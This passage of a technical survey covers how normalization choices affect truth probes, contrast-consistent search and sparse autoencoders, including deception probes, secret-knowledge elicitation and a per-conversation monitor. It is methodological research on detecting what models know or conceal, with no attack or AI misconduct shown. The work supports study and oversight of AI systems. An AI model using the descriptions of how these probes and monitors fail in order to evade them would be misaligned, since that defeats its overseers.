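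Recent studies of language models normalize activations differently. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) scales each activation to length 1, does not standardize, and sets C, the inverse of the penalty strength, to 1. *Temporal Preference Concepts* standardizes and uses C = 0.1. These values of C are not comparable. If an activation has length 1 and 4,096 coordinates with equal variances, each variance is at most 1/4,096, so at the same C a given classifier incurs at least 4,096 times the penalty it would after standardization. Anyone who copies a penalty from another study must therefore also copy its normalization. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) copied both when it reproduced an earlier deception probe, using λ = 10 on activations normalized with the training distribution.

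The probing library lmprobe normalizes each layer by default when a probe uses several layers, according to its guide, *Preprocessing*. The guide recommends standardization for quick experiments because it has "no hyperparameter", but standardizing changes the effect of the probe's penalty strength, which is a hyperparameter.

### Test data with a different class balance

Researchers must also decide whether to standardize new data with statistics from the training data or from the new data itself. Suppose true statements average +1 along a probe's direction and false ones −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each class. If half the training statements are true, their mean is 0, and a threshold at 0 classifies 98% of them correctly.

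Now suppose 90% of the test statements are true. Subtracting the training mean still gives 98% accuracy. But the test set's mean is 0.8, and subtracting that instead moves the true statements to an average of 0.2 and the false ones to −1.8. About a third of the true statements then fall below the threshold, and accuracy drops to 69%, which is worse than the 90% from answering "true" every time. If all the test statements are true, subtracting their mean reduces accuracy to 50%.

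Accuracy reveals this error, but AUROC may not. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change it.

An unbalanced training set can cause the same problem. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) centers its activations and trains a probe without an intercept, so the boundary between "true" and "false" must pass through the mean of the data. That boundary would be well placed if the training data were balanced, but not if 90% of the statements were true.

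If a different prompt format shifts every activation by the same amount, subtracting the new data's mean cancels the shift. This works if the class balance is the same as in the training data. Reusing the training mean works if the offset hasn't changed, even if the class balance has. *On Target Shift in Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2019) points out that most methods for adapting a classifier to new data assume unchanged label proportions, and can be provably suboptimal when the proportions change. It proposes estimating the new proportions and reweighting the examples to match. A monitor that checks one conversation at a time has no test set to average over, so it has to use stored statistics.

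### Contrast-consistent search

Supervised probes need labels, and human labels can contain mistakes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a truth direction without labels. It starts with yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two versions of each, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". The model's activations for the two versions, φᵢ⁺ and φᵢ⁻, form a contrast pair.

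The two versions differ in their last word and in whether the answer is true. To remove the effect of the last word, CCS centers the two halves separately, subtracting the mean of the "yes" activations, μ⁺, from each φᵢ⁺ and the mean of the "no" activations, μ⁻, from each φᵢ⁻. Burns and colleagues also divided each half by a single number based on the average length of its activations, but considered this less essential.

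A linear probe then converts each centered activation into a probability that the answer is true, p⁺ for the "yes" version and p⁻ for the "no" version. Training minimizes the average over all pairs of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Assigning 0.5 to everything would satisfy it, so the second term, the confidence loss, rewards making one of the probabilities small. The loss does not determine which side of the boundary means "true", so the reported accuracy is the higher of the accuracies under the two labelings.

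A simpler variant uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the first principal component of the differences between the centered activations in each pair, then splits the questions at zero along that component.

Burns and colleagues tested both methods on ten datasets. Averaged over five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate and the PCA variant 70.1%, compared with 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate after an adjustment that made half of them "yes". Both this adjustment and the centering step in CCS assume balanced data, and the study balanced the labels in every dataset.

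### The balance assumption

Let tᵢ be +1 if "yes" is the true answer to question i and −1 if "no" is. A simple model of the two activations is

φᵢ⁺ = aᵢ + u + tᵢf

φᵢ⁻ = aᵢ − u − tᵢf

Here aᵢ is what the two versions share, u is the effect of the last word, and f is the truth direction. If "yes" is true for a share p of the questions, the average of tᵢ is 2p − 1. Centering each half and taking the difference gives

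2[tᵢ − (2p − 1)]f

The effect of the last word has disappeared, as intended, but so has the average of the truth feature. The bracket equals 2(1 − p) when "yes" is true and −2p when it is false, so its mean square is

p · 4(1 − p)² + (1 − p) · 4p² = 4p(1 − p)

Before centering, the mean square of tᵢ is 1, so the result is the share of the truth feature's mean square that remains in the pair differences.

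| Share of questions with "yes" true | Bracket when "yes" is true | Bracket when "yes" is false | Variance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| 70% | 0.6 | −1.4 | 84% |
| 90% | 0.2 | −1.8 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.02 | −1.98 | 4% |
| 100% | 0 | none | 0% |

When p = 1, every "yes" answer is true and every "no" answer is false, so subtracting the average effect of the word also subtracts truth. Supervised probes can face a similar ambiguity. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes probes fitted to contexts in which a model complies with its instructions. Truth and the prescribed answer can't be separated in those data, so the probe can fail even though truth is still linearly recoverable.

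The shrinkage matters most when another feature also has high variance in the pair differences. Suppose that feature has half the variance that truth has in balanced data. The PCA variant then finds truth at p = 0.5 but finds the other feature once p exceeds about 0.85. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation may enlarge the remaining truth signal, but it also enlarges any noise in the same coordinates.

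In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested the balance assumption. They gave Llama 3.1 8B correct and incorrect solutions to grade-school math problems, and varied the share of correct ones in the training set from 0% to 100%. CCS and the PCA variant did much worse when all the training solutions were correct than when half were, as the formula predicts. But when all were incorrect, both did at least as well as on balanced data.

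This contradicts the simple model, which treats p = 0 and p = 1 alike. A possible explanation is that the probed model represents truth by degrees. If it represents some wrong solutions as clearly false and others as nearly true, the truth feature varies even within a set of wrong solutions, and centering does not remove that variation. Correct solutions may vary less. The experiment did not test this explanation, but the result shows that 4p(1 − p) is not a reliable estimate of accuracy.

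The same study tested a more realistic case of imbalance, detecting malicious sequences of computer commands when nearly all the training examples were safe. When 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, no method that used this training set achieved an AUROC above 0.75. A supervised probe trained only on simple comparisons of numbers reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 with the 8B model.

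### Features that compete with truth

Balanced data do not guarantee that CCS will find truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any binary feature of the questions can minimize the loss. Let h be 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, in any pattern, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

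The theorem does not show that a linear probe can express every such pattern, or that training would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds in practice.

One experiment used prompts that asked whether a movie review's sentiment was positive or negative, with "Banana" added to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. With the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods predicted sentiment no better than chance. The PCA variant instead accurately separated the prompts by the added word. Many of the CCS probes did too, some perfectly. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights.

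The effect of a word added to both versions of a question may not cancel in the pair difference. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model can represent combinations of features, so the difference between the "positive" and "negative" versions may depend on whether the prompt says "Banana" or "Shed". In the notation above, this adds dᵢg to φᵢ⁺ and subtracts it from φᵢ⁻, where dᵢ is +1 for one word and −1 for the other. Because the words are evenly split, dᵢ averages to zero and centering leaves all of this term in place. If one of the words appeared in only 1% of prompts, the term's variance would be just 4% of what it is with an even split.

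Laurito and colleagues also show why the loss favors such a feature. If X and Y are the projections of a pair's two centered activations onto some direction, the variance of their difference is

E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

The first two terms are large when the projections are far from zero, which makes the probe confident. The last term adds to the variance when the projections have opposite signs, which makes the probe consistent. CCS therefore tends to find directions in which the pair differences vary a lot, as PCA does explicitly. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and the PCA variant agreed on individual questions more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

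A more realistic experiment added the opinion of a fictional expert, Alice, chosen at random to be positive or negative for each review. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether the answer repeats the word Alice used, rather than a representation of what she believes.

In another experiment, Alice dislikes capitalism, so she answers examples about companies incorrectly and all others correctly. Almost half the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies, but the PCA variant remained accurate. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this result with three other models.

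### Normalizing within clusters

Laurito and colleagues proposed Cluster-Norm to remove distracting features. They average the two activations in each pair, group the averages with a clustering algorithm, and then standardize the "yes" and "no" halves separately within each group. If one group contains the "Banana" prompts and another the "Shed" prompts, dᵢ is constant within each group, so subtracting the group means removes dᵢg along with u.

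They tested the method on movie reviews with Mistral-7B. The table gives accuracy on the reviews' actual sentiment.

| Distraction | Method | Normalized over the whole dataset | Cluster-Norm | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words | PCA variant | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion | PCA variant | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

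This is good evidence that the choice of reference population caused much of the failure with random words, because the model and the probing methods stayed the same. The PCA variant barely improved in the test with Alice's opinion. Cluster-Norm also had almost no effect when the researchers changed the prompt's general instructions instead of adding a distraction. Accuracy still depended on whether the prompt included an instruction to interpret claims literally.

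The method assumes that the pair average reflects the distraction but not the truth. In the simple model, the truth terms cancel and the average is exactly aᵢ. But the language model may represent the right answer before it reads "Yes" or "No". After an enthusiastic movie review, for example, both versions of the prompt probably contain information about positive sentiment, which is then part of aᵢ. If the algorithm grouped the pairs by that information, "positive" would be the right answer for everything in one group and nothing in the other. The share p would be 1 or 0 in each group, and centering would remove the truth feature completely, even from a balanced dataset. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and say that it seems to hold in practice. The improvement with random words suggests that, in that experiment, the algorithm grouped the pairs mainly by those words.

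Centering a small cluster also removes some of the signal by chance. With balanced data, centering a cluster of n questions leaves an average of 1 − 1/n of the truth feature's variance. For n = 5, the smallest cluster the study allowed, that is 80%.

### Recent work on unsupervised truth probes

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) measured how much each part of the CCS loss contributes to accuracy. On five datasets where CCS was 87–100% accurate with Llama 2 7B, probes trained with only the consistency loss were 60–70% accurate, and those trained with only the confidence loss were 81–100% accurate. The confidence loss moved the probe toward the leading principal components, which often included truth on these datasets.

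They concluded that a probe should use a direction in which the pair differences are large relative to the variance of the activations. One version of their method divides the summed squares of the pair differences by the summed squares of the activations. This ratio is 2 if the two halves of every pair are exact opposites in that direction, 1 if they are unrelated, and 0 if they are identical. Unlike ordinary PCA, this version gives the same ratios after any invertible linear rescaling, because it effectively whitens the activations first. This addresses a concern raised by Burns and colleagues that variance is not intrinsic to a network's behavior, because one can rescale a direction and adjust later layers to compensate.

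The new method's advantage over the PCA variant was clearest when Schouten and Bloem read activations at the final period of each sentence. On three datasets, the PCA variant was 51–56% accurate there, while both versions of the new method reached 93–99%. Those activations contained information about truth, but it was in the second or fourth principal component of the differences instead of the first.

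The method also ranks directions, which can reveal that a dataset contains several competing features. On a dataset about causes and effects, the first direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, and the second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy. A researcher still has to look at examples to work out what each direction represents.

Another option is to avoid centering. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) subtracts the activation for a false statement from that for a matching true one, and finds the dominant direction of these differences. Swapping "true" and "false" within any pair reverses the sign of its difference but does not change the direction found, so class balance does not matter unless the differences are centered. The paper acknowledges that the procedure is not fully unsupervised, because someone must know which statement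 is true to write the pairs. CCS does not require knowing which statement is true, but its pairs all have the same two endings, and centering to remove the effect of those endings makes class balance matter.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compares CCS with a method that does not use probes. The method searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. Its accuracy was 77.0% on the math problems, where CCS reached 67.0%, and 90.9% on questions about common misconceptions, where CCS reached 63.0%. The comparison favors CCS, since its figures use the best layer and the better of the two possible signs.

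Even so, none of the unsupervised methods that Canavan and colleagues tested, including those based on prompting, was reliable across their experiments. When a prompt to Llama 3.1 8B mentioned a professor who agreed with one of two solutions at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. Cluster-Norm succeeded with random words but did not appreciably improve CCS or the PCA variant in the professor experiment.

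For unbalanced data, Canavan and colleagues suggest assigning rough labels with a weak classifier and resampling the training set to balance those labels. Suppose 90% of the examples are true and the classifier is right 80% of the time for both classes. Sampling equal numbers of examples labeled "true" and "false" lowers the actual share of true examples only to 83% and raises the variance left after centering from 36% to 56%. Even a fairly accurate classifier therefore corrects only part of the imbalance. The classifier's errors may also correlate with the distracting features that mislead the probe.

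## Scaling, filtering and massive activations in sparse autoencoders

Before training a sparse autoencoder, researchers usually center the activations, rescale them and drop certain tokens. Because a sparse autoencoder, like CCS, learns without labels, they cannot use accuracy on labeled examples to check whether these steps have hidden or exaggerated a feature.

### Subtracting a mean or learning a bias

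With its bias terms included, a typical SAE computes

a = act(W(x − b) + e)

x̂ = Da + b

The columns of D are the dictionary entries, usually kept at length 1. The function "act" sets negative values to zero, and in a TopK SAE it also keeps only the k largest values. The SAE subtracts b before encoding and adds it back afterward, so b acts as a mean. Researchers can set b to the mean of the training data, or start it at zero and learn it during training.

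Training may not find it in time, as Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, showed. If both biases start at zero, an entry with encoder weights w receives

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first term is the same for every token. If it is negative enough, the entry never activates. An inactive entry receives no gradient, so its own weights stay the same and it remains "dead" unless b changes.

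The risk depends on γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, the length of the mean divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For randomly chosen weights, the share of entries that stay negative on all of 100,000 tokens is about Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share is almost zero at γ = 1, 20% at γ = 5 and 39% at γ = 15. In a TopK SAE, additional entries die because they never rank among the k largest. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with death from staying negative and 0.89 with death from never ranking among the k largest.

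In artificial data with γ of 5 or less, b came within about 1% of the mean after 200,000 training steps. With γ of 30 or more, it had covered only 50–70% of the distance to the mean after 2 million steps. Starting b at the center of the data avoids this delay. For AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures, this reduced the share of dictionary entries dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. For ESM3, another protein model, a centered dictionary with 2,048 entries captured 100 of 187 biological concepts, while an uncentered one with 8,192 entries captured 73.

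Centering made little difference in GPT-2 and Pythia, where γ is low. Simon and colleagues could train dictionaries without dead entries for every language model they tried. Centering also failed to revive most entries in a genomic model with nearly all its variance in four directions, but whitening worked.

### One scale for the whole dataset

Many researchers also multiply every activation by a constant c. With an L1 penalty, this is equivalent to changing the penalty. If a code a reconstructs x as Da, then the code ca reconstructs cx as D(ca), with loss

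‖cx − D(ca)‖² + λ‖ca‖₁ = c²[‖x − Da‖² + (λ/c)‖a‖₁]

The factor c² does not affect which code minimizes the loss, so a penalty of λ on the scaled data is equivalent to a penalty of λ/c on the original data, provided that the dictionary entries keep a fixed length and the biases scale with the data. For example, doubling every activation while keeping λ fixed halves the effective penalty.

Some SAEs instead penalize the number of active entries, which scaling does not change, so the equivalent penalty is λ/c². A TopK SAE has no penalty, so its best solution stays the same, although scaling can still affect how easily training finds it.

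Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained more than 400 SAEs on the layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Raw activation lengths can differ between layers by orders of magnitude, so they scaled each layer's activations to a mean squared length of 1, which made the same sparsity coefficient λ more suitable for every layer. After training, they folded the scaling constant into the weights so that the released SAEs accept raw activations. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) likewise folds a mean and standard deviation into the weights. This is convenient, but it lets people use a dictionary without knowing which data determined its scale.

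The choice of data can change the scaling factor substantially. Suppose the first token's activation in every input has norm 1,000 and all others have norm 100. The root mean square norm is 109 for inputs of 512 tokens and 202 for inputs of 32 tokens. If a researcher divides activations by this number and keeps λ fixed, using the shorter inputs raises the effective L1 penalty on ordinary tokens by a factor of 1.9, or 3.4 if the penalty counts active entries. If the first tokens were excluded, input length would make no difference.

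### A separate scale for each token

Unit normalization multiplies each token's activation x by c = 1/‖x‖, so the effective L1 penalty on the original data becomes λ‖x‖. It also weights each token's loss by c² = 1/‖x‖², which varies between tokens. If one token's activation has ten times the norm of another's, its effective penalty is ten times as large and its loss gets a hundredth of the weight in training.

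If the dictionary entries are orthogonal and λ is 0.2, the best code uses an entry only when the activation extends more than λ/2 = 0.1 along it. After unit normalization, this threshold is a tenth of the activation's original length. The legal marker in the earlier example, A = (10, 2, 0), accounts for about a fifth of the length, so the SAE represents it. On a token whose activation has length 1,000, the same marker accounts for only 0.2% and disappears from the code. A single scale for the dataset would treat the marker the same way on both tokens, but the few tokens with very long activations would then dominate the reconstruction error.

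In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used unit normalization for OpenAI's SAEs on GPT-2 and GPT-4. They first subtracted each activation's average over its own coordinates, which is different from subtracting the dataset mean. They mainly used TopK SAEs, which have no sparsity penalty, so normalization changed only how much each token counted in the training loss.

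Unit normalization makes x and 2x identical, so no dictionary entry can represent length. *ScopeSAE* (2026), which trains one SAE on activations from many layers, stores each token's mean and standard deviation to restore the original scale afterward. The language model then receives activations with their length restored, but the dictionary entries still do not depend on it.

The order of centering and normalization also matters. Take two activations, (10, 2) and (10, 0.2), that express a feature at different strengths on top of a common offset of (10, 0). Normalizing them first gives roughly (0.98, 0.20) and (1.00, 0.02), which preserves the tenfold difference. Subtracting the offset first gives (0, 2) and (0, 0.2), and normalization then turns both into (0, 1), which removes the difference in feature strength.

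A long activation can also activate entries that it barely resembles, because an entry's usual score, w·x, is the cosine between w and x multiplied by both lengths. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) found that features in standard SAEs responded to activation length, and that removing the length factor from the score recovered features that encode content. On very long activations, the standard SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the input, compared with 0.55 times for the modified SAE. Discarding length is probably a good choice for finding topics, but a poor one for studying differences between languages if their activations differ in length, as they do in Qwen3-32B.

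Normalizing each token does not replace centering. For ESM3, this normalization reduced the share of dead dictionary entries from about 75% to 20%, but Simon and colleagues found that the resulting dictionary captured fewer biological concepts than one trained without normalization.

### Dropping tokens

Lieberum and colleagues excluded start-of-text, end-of-text and padding tokens from training and evaluation. Massive activations often occur at these tokens, so excluding them can change the covariance completely. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the first principal component's share of the variance at the middle layer of several models, using inputs of up to 128 tokens.

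| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Without special tokens either |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 4% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 3% | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77% | 67% | 15% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Dropping the first token solves the problem in GPT-2 but barely affects Qwen. The result can also depend on a tokenizer setting. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama without its automatic start-of-text token, PC1 still explained 91% of the variance after they excluded the first position.

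A researcher can instead drop every activation longer than some cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried this on GPT-2 with a cutoff of ten times the median length. The resulting SAE left 9.3% of the variance in the remaining tokens unexplained, versus 9.4% for a standard SAE. But when they replaced all the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's loss was 5.32, versus 4.11 with the standard SAE. Filtering is harmless only if nobody later applies the SAE to the kind of token the filter removed.

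### How PC1 hides reconstruction error

Researchers usually judge an SAE by the fraction of variance it leaves unexplained, which is its squared error divided by the error from always predicting the mean activation. To see how massive activations affect this score, split the error into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it. The two squared lengths add up to the total:

‖x − x̂‖² = ‖error along PC1‖² + ‖error outside PC1‖²

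Let w₁ be PC1's share of the variance. Averaging over tokens and dividing by the total variance gives

total error = w₁ · (PC1 error) + (1 − w₁) · (content error)

Each error here is a fraction of the variance in its own part of the space. Delisle and Tan call everything outside PC1 "content".

They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active entries per token on ten language models, using 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. In the nine models with a detailed breakdown, the SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, and less than 0.3% of the total error lay along it. The first term is therefore close to zero, and the content error is about 1/(1 − w₁) times the total error.

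In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 accounts for 99.888% of the variance, and the SAE misses 33% of the variance outside PC1 (the content error). The total error is about 0.00112 × 0.33 = 0.00037, so the SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance. The total error is about 890 times smaller than the content error.

The table gives this breakdown for six of the models. The last two columns show how many of each SAE's 50 most important features recur in another training run, first for standard SAEs and then for SAEs trained with PC1 removed.

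| Model | Variance on PC1 | Total error | Content error | Recurring features, standard | Recurring features, PC1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33% | 6% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.4% | 14% | 5.5% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.8% | 26% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.9% | 23% | 6% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 21% | 87% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 22% | 92% | 94.5% |

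The Qwen SAE's total error is more than a hundred times lower than that of the Gemma SAEs, but its content error, 33%, is the highest of the six. That does not make it useless, since in a similar test, PC1 plus the best 64 other principal components for each token left 47% of the content unexplained.

A weak baseline can inflate other scores too. Gao and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-4 with their largest SAE's reconstructions and recovered 98.2% of the performance lost by setting those activations to zero. But the model performed only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

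### Important features that do not recur

If a feature matters to a model, one would expect SAEs trained from different random starting weights to find it consistently. Delisle and Tan measured a feature's importance by setting it to zero in the SAE's reconstruction and recording how much the language model's loss increased. They counted a feature as recurring if another run's dictionary had an entry whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

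In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features failed to recur, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Results were similar in four other models. Across all the models, the larger PC1's share of the variance, the fewer top features recurred (correlation −0.93).

The explanation is that an SAE can build PC1 in many interchangeable ways. Let v be the direction of PC1 and u any direction at right angles to it. Two dictionary entries at an angle θ on either side of v are

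d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

Adding the two entries in equal amounts cancels u, so giving each a strength of a/(2 cos θ) reconstructs a component av exactly. Any u and almost any θ will work, so two training runs can learn entirely different entries and reconstruct PC1 equally well.

These entries also look more important than they are. Removing one of the pair leaves nothing to cancel the other's u component, and the squared error becomes a²/(4 cos² θ). At θ = 80°, this is 8.3a², while removing both entries, which deletes PC1 altogether, gives a squared error of only a².

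The measurements fit this account. In each model, 38 to 106 dictionary entries (about 1%) were partly aligned with PC1, and almost none of them recurred. In four models, removing only the part of each top feature outside PC1 reproduced 88–100% of the increase in loss, even though the reconstruction of PC1 stayed intact.

The choice of tokens for ranking features also matters. When Delisle and Tan left the first position out of the ranking for GPT-2, the share of top features that recurred rose from 5.5% to 70% without retraining. The original ranking had mostly measured damage at that one unusual token. The share was 83% when they replaced a feature's active values with other nonzero values it takes, instead of with zero.

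### The effect of an L1 penalty

A TopK SAE limits how many entries are active but not how strongly, so all of these reconstructions count as equally good. An L1 penalty favors a single entry along v, which has strength a, over the pair above, which has a combined strength of a/cos θ, or 5.8a at 80°.

Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to their TopK SAEs for GPT-2. The share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the number of active entries and the content error each changed by less than 1%. SAEs that use an L1 penalty instead of TopK also had recurrence rates of 95–100% in all eight models tested.

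This is strong evidence that the missing penalty allows the instability. With the penalty, the number of partly aligned entries rose from 65 to 1,307, and they still made up 73% of the top 50, but separate runs now mostly agreed on them. The two-entry example would suggest that the penalty replaces these entries with one aligned entry. The example therefore explains why many solutions are possible without a penalty, but not which solution training reaches with one.

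Starting one entry along PC1 also breaks the tie. It raised recurrence in GPT-2 from 5.5% to 68% but increased the content error from 14.9% to 16.5%.

### Removing PC1 and adding it back

Delisle and Tan mainly propose removing PC1 from the SAE's input. They center each activation, subtract its component along PC1, and train the SAE on what remains. Before passing the reconstruction back to the language model, they add back the mean and the original PC1 component. The model still receives the large values it depends on, but the dictionary no longer has to reconstruct them.

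The repair made the top features recur and also reduced the content error by 34% in Qwen and by 1–5% in the other models. In Qwen, the damage from inserting the SAE into the model fell by 44%. Part of the improvement comes from freeing active entries, since a standard SAE uses about 63 of its 64 on PC1 when it encodes a massive activation. The repair also stores one extra number per token, the PC1 component. When the SAE was limited to 63 active entries to compensate, 99% of the improvement in content error remained in Qwen and 68–80% in three other models.

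For an existing SAE, a researcher can keep the dictionary unchanged and rank its entries by importance after excluding those partly aligned with PC1. This removes at most 4% of the entries, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 recur.

The new rankings also did better in a steering test. Delisle and Tan chose five of the top 50 features and tried to switch a model's preferred verb between "is" and "are" by copying those features' values from another sentence. This never worked with the original ranking in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. Excluding the PC1-aligned entries raised the success rate to 9% in GPT-2, 32% in Pythia-1.4B and 4% in Qwen, while the rate in Gemma-2-2B stayed at about 65%.

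Removing PC1 left little room for improvement in the Gemma-2 models, where most of the top features already recurred. For Gemma-2-9B, the change was within the margin of error. In every model, removing PC1 changed the average accuracy of probes that used 20 SAE features to classify sentiment, news topics and emotions by less than one percentage point. Language models' descriptions of the top features became more accurate for GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen, but less accurate for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. In most models, between a third and a half of all features in the dictionary still failed to recur.

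The method also assumes that PC1 does not represent content, and several results support this. In Pythia-1.4B, the PC1 component is almost perfectly correlated with activation length, and its direction has a cosine of 0.95 with the mean, so PC1 nearly coincides with the common offset. Probes given only PC1 averaged 38–40% accuracy on the four classification tasks, compared with 79–86% for full activations.

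But the language models use PC1. Replacing its value with the overall average raised Llama's loss from 2.60 to 4.61 and Qwen's from 2.58 to 8.44. When Delisle and Tan instead used the average for each token position, Llama's loss did not change, which suggests that its PC1 mostly encodes whether a token comes first. Qwen's loss still rose to 4.44, so its PC1 also distinguishes tokens at the same position. The case for setting PC1 aside is therefore weaker in Qwen, the model with the most dramatic results. Anyone who studies only the repaired dictionary will miss whatever PC1 does in Qwen.

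### Comparing released dictionaries

Delisle and Tan also calculated the ratio of content error to total error for dictionaries released by other groups. A ratio near 1 means that PC1 has little effect on the reported score. The table gives the median for each group, except for the filtered Qwen Scope figure, which is a typical value for the early and middle layers.

| Dictionaries | Tokens and scale used for the measurement | Ratio |
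|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | No start, end or padding tokens | 1.02 |
| Gemma Scope | No start, end or padding tokens | 1.05 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | No start, end or padding tokens | 2.1 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | Each activation scaled to length 1 | 1.03 |
| Pythia-160M | All tokens, in inputs of 2,049 | 1.49 |
| Qwen Scope | All tokens | 98.8 |
| Qwen Scope | Without the longest 0.8% of activations | about 1.03 |

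For one of OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, they found a ratio of 1.03 for normalized activations and 10.9 for the same activations in their original units. If the error along PC1 is negligible, PC1 accounts for about 3% of the variance in the first case and 91% in the second. Normalization gives every token's activation vector the same length, so a few massive activations can no longer account for most of the variance. The dictionary is the same in both cases, and the ratio depends on the choice of whether to give longer activation vectors more weight.

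The ratio also depends on input length. For the Pythia dictionary, it was 1.5 with 2,049-token inputs but 8.1 with 128-token inputs, because first tokens make up a larger share of shorter inputs. Excluding special tokens is not always enough, since Gemma Scope 2, which covers the newer Gemma 3 models, still had a ratio of 2.1 without them.

Qwen Scope removed extremely long activation vectors before training but did not specify a cutoff. At an early layer, its dictionaries did worse than predicting the mean when scored on all tokens, but explained 76–79% of the variance when the longest 0.8% of vectors were removed. Comparisons between published scores therefore mean little unless they use the same tokens and scale.

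### Why SAEs give misleading descriptions of steering vectors

A steering vector has the same number of coordinates as an activation, so one might try to interpret it by passing it through an SAE. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) tested this in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* They used 340 pairs of prompts to build a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. They decomposed this vector with a Gemma Scope SAE and also passed in a vector of zeros for comparison.

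| Feature | Strength for the corrigibility vector | Strength for the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| 15603 | 36.3 | 35.9 |
| 7589 | 18.9 | 19.8 |
| 2350 | 11.4 | 10.7 |

The same four features are among the top five for both vectors, so the result is almost no evidence about corrigibility. The overlap comes from the centering step, in which the SAE subtracts b, a vector close to the mean activation, from its input. This removes the offset that ordinary activations share. But a steering vector v is a difference between two means, so the offset has already cancelled, and the encoder receives v − b, where b is much larger than v. In Gemma Scope, this subtraction is folded into the encoder's bias. Ordinary activations have a large negative component along the direction of feature 4888, and a large positive bias compensates. A steering vector lacks the offset, so the bias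 alone activates the feature.

Scaling the steering vector to the length of an ordinary activation does not restore the missing offset. Adding the mean activation to the vector before encoding would do so, but a second problem would remain.

A steering vector can reduce a feature as well as increase it, but SAE features cannot have negative strengths. Of the features that were active on either positive or negative corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative ones. When the SAE decomposes the steering vector, it gives these features a strength of zero, as though they were irrelevant.

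A reduction in one feature can also appear as an increase in another. Feature 14004 was active on the negative prompts but not the positive ones, so the steering vector points away from it. The cosine between features 14004 and 3517 is −0.82, so moving 3 units away from feature 14004 moves about 2.5 units toward feature 3517. The SAE's decomposition of the steering vector therefore includes feature 3517, even though it was rarely active on either kind of prompt.

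Mayne and colleagues suggested encoding the positive and negative activations separately and then subtracting the codes. Both inputs would then be ordinary activations, and the difference could be negative. The decoder's bias would cancel too:

x₊ − x₋ = D(a₊ − a₋) + (r₊ − r₋)

Here r₊ and r₋ are the parts of each activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The last term is the main weakness of the approach because the difference between two similar activations can be small compared with either one, so even a modest reconstruction error may hide much of that difference.

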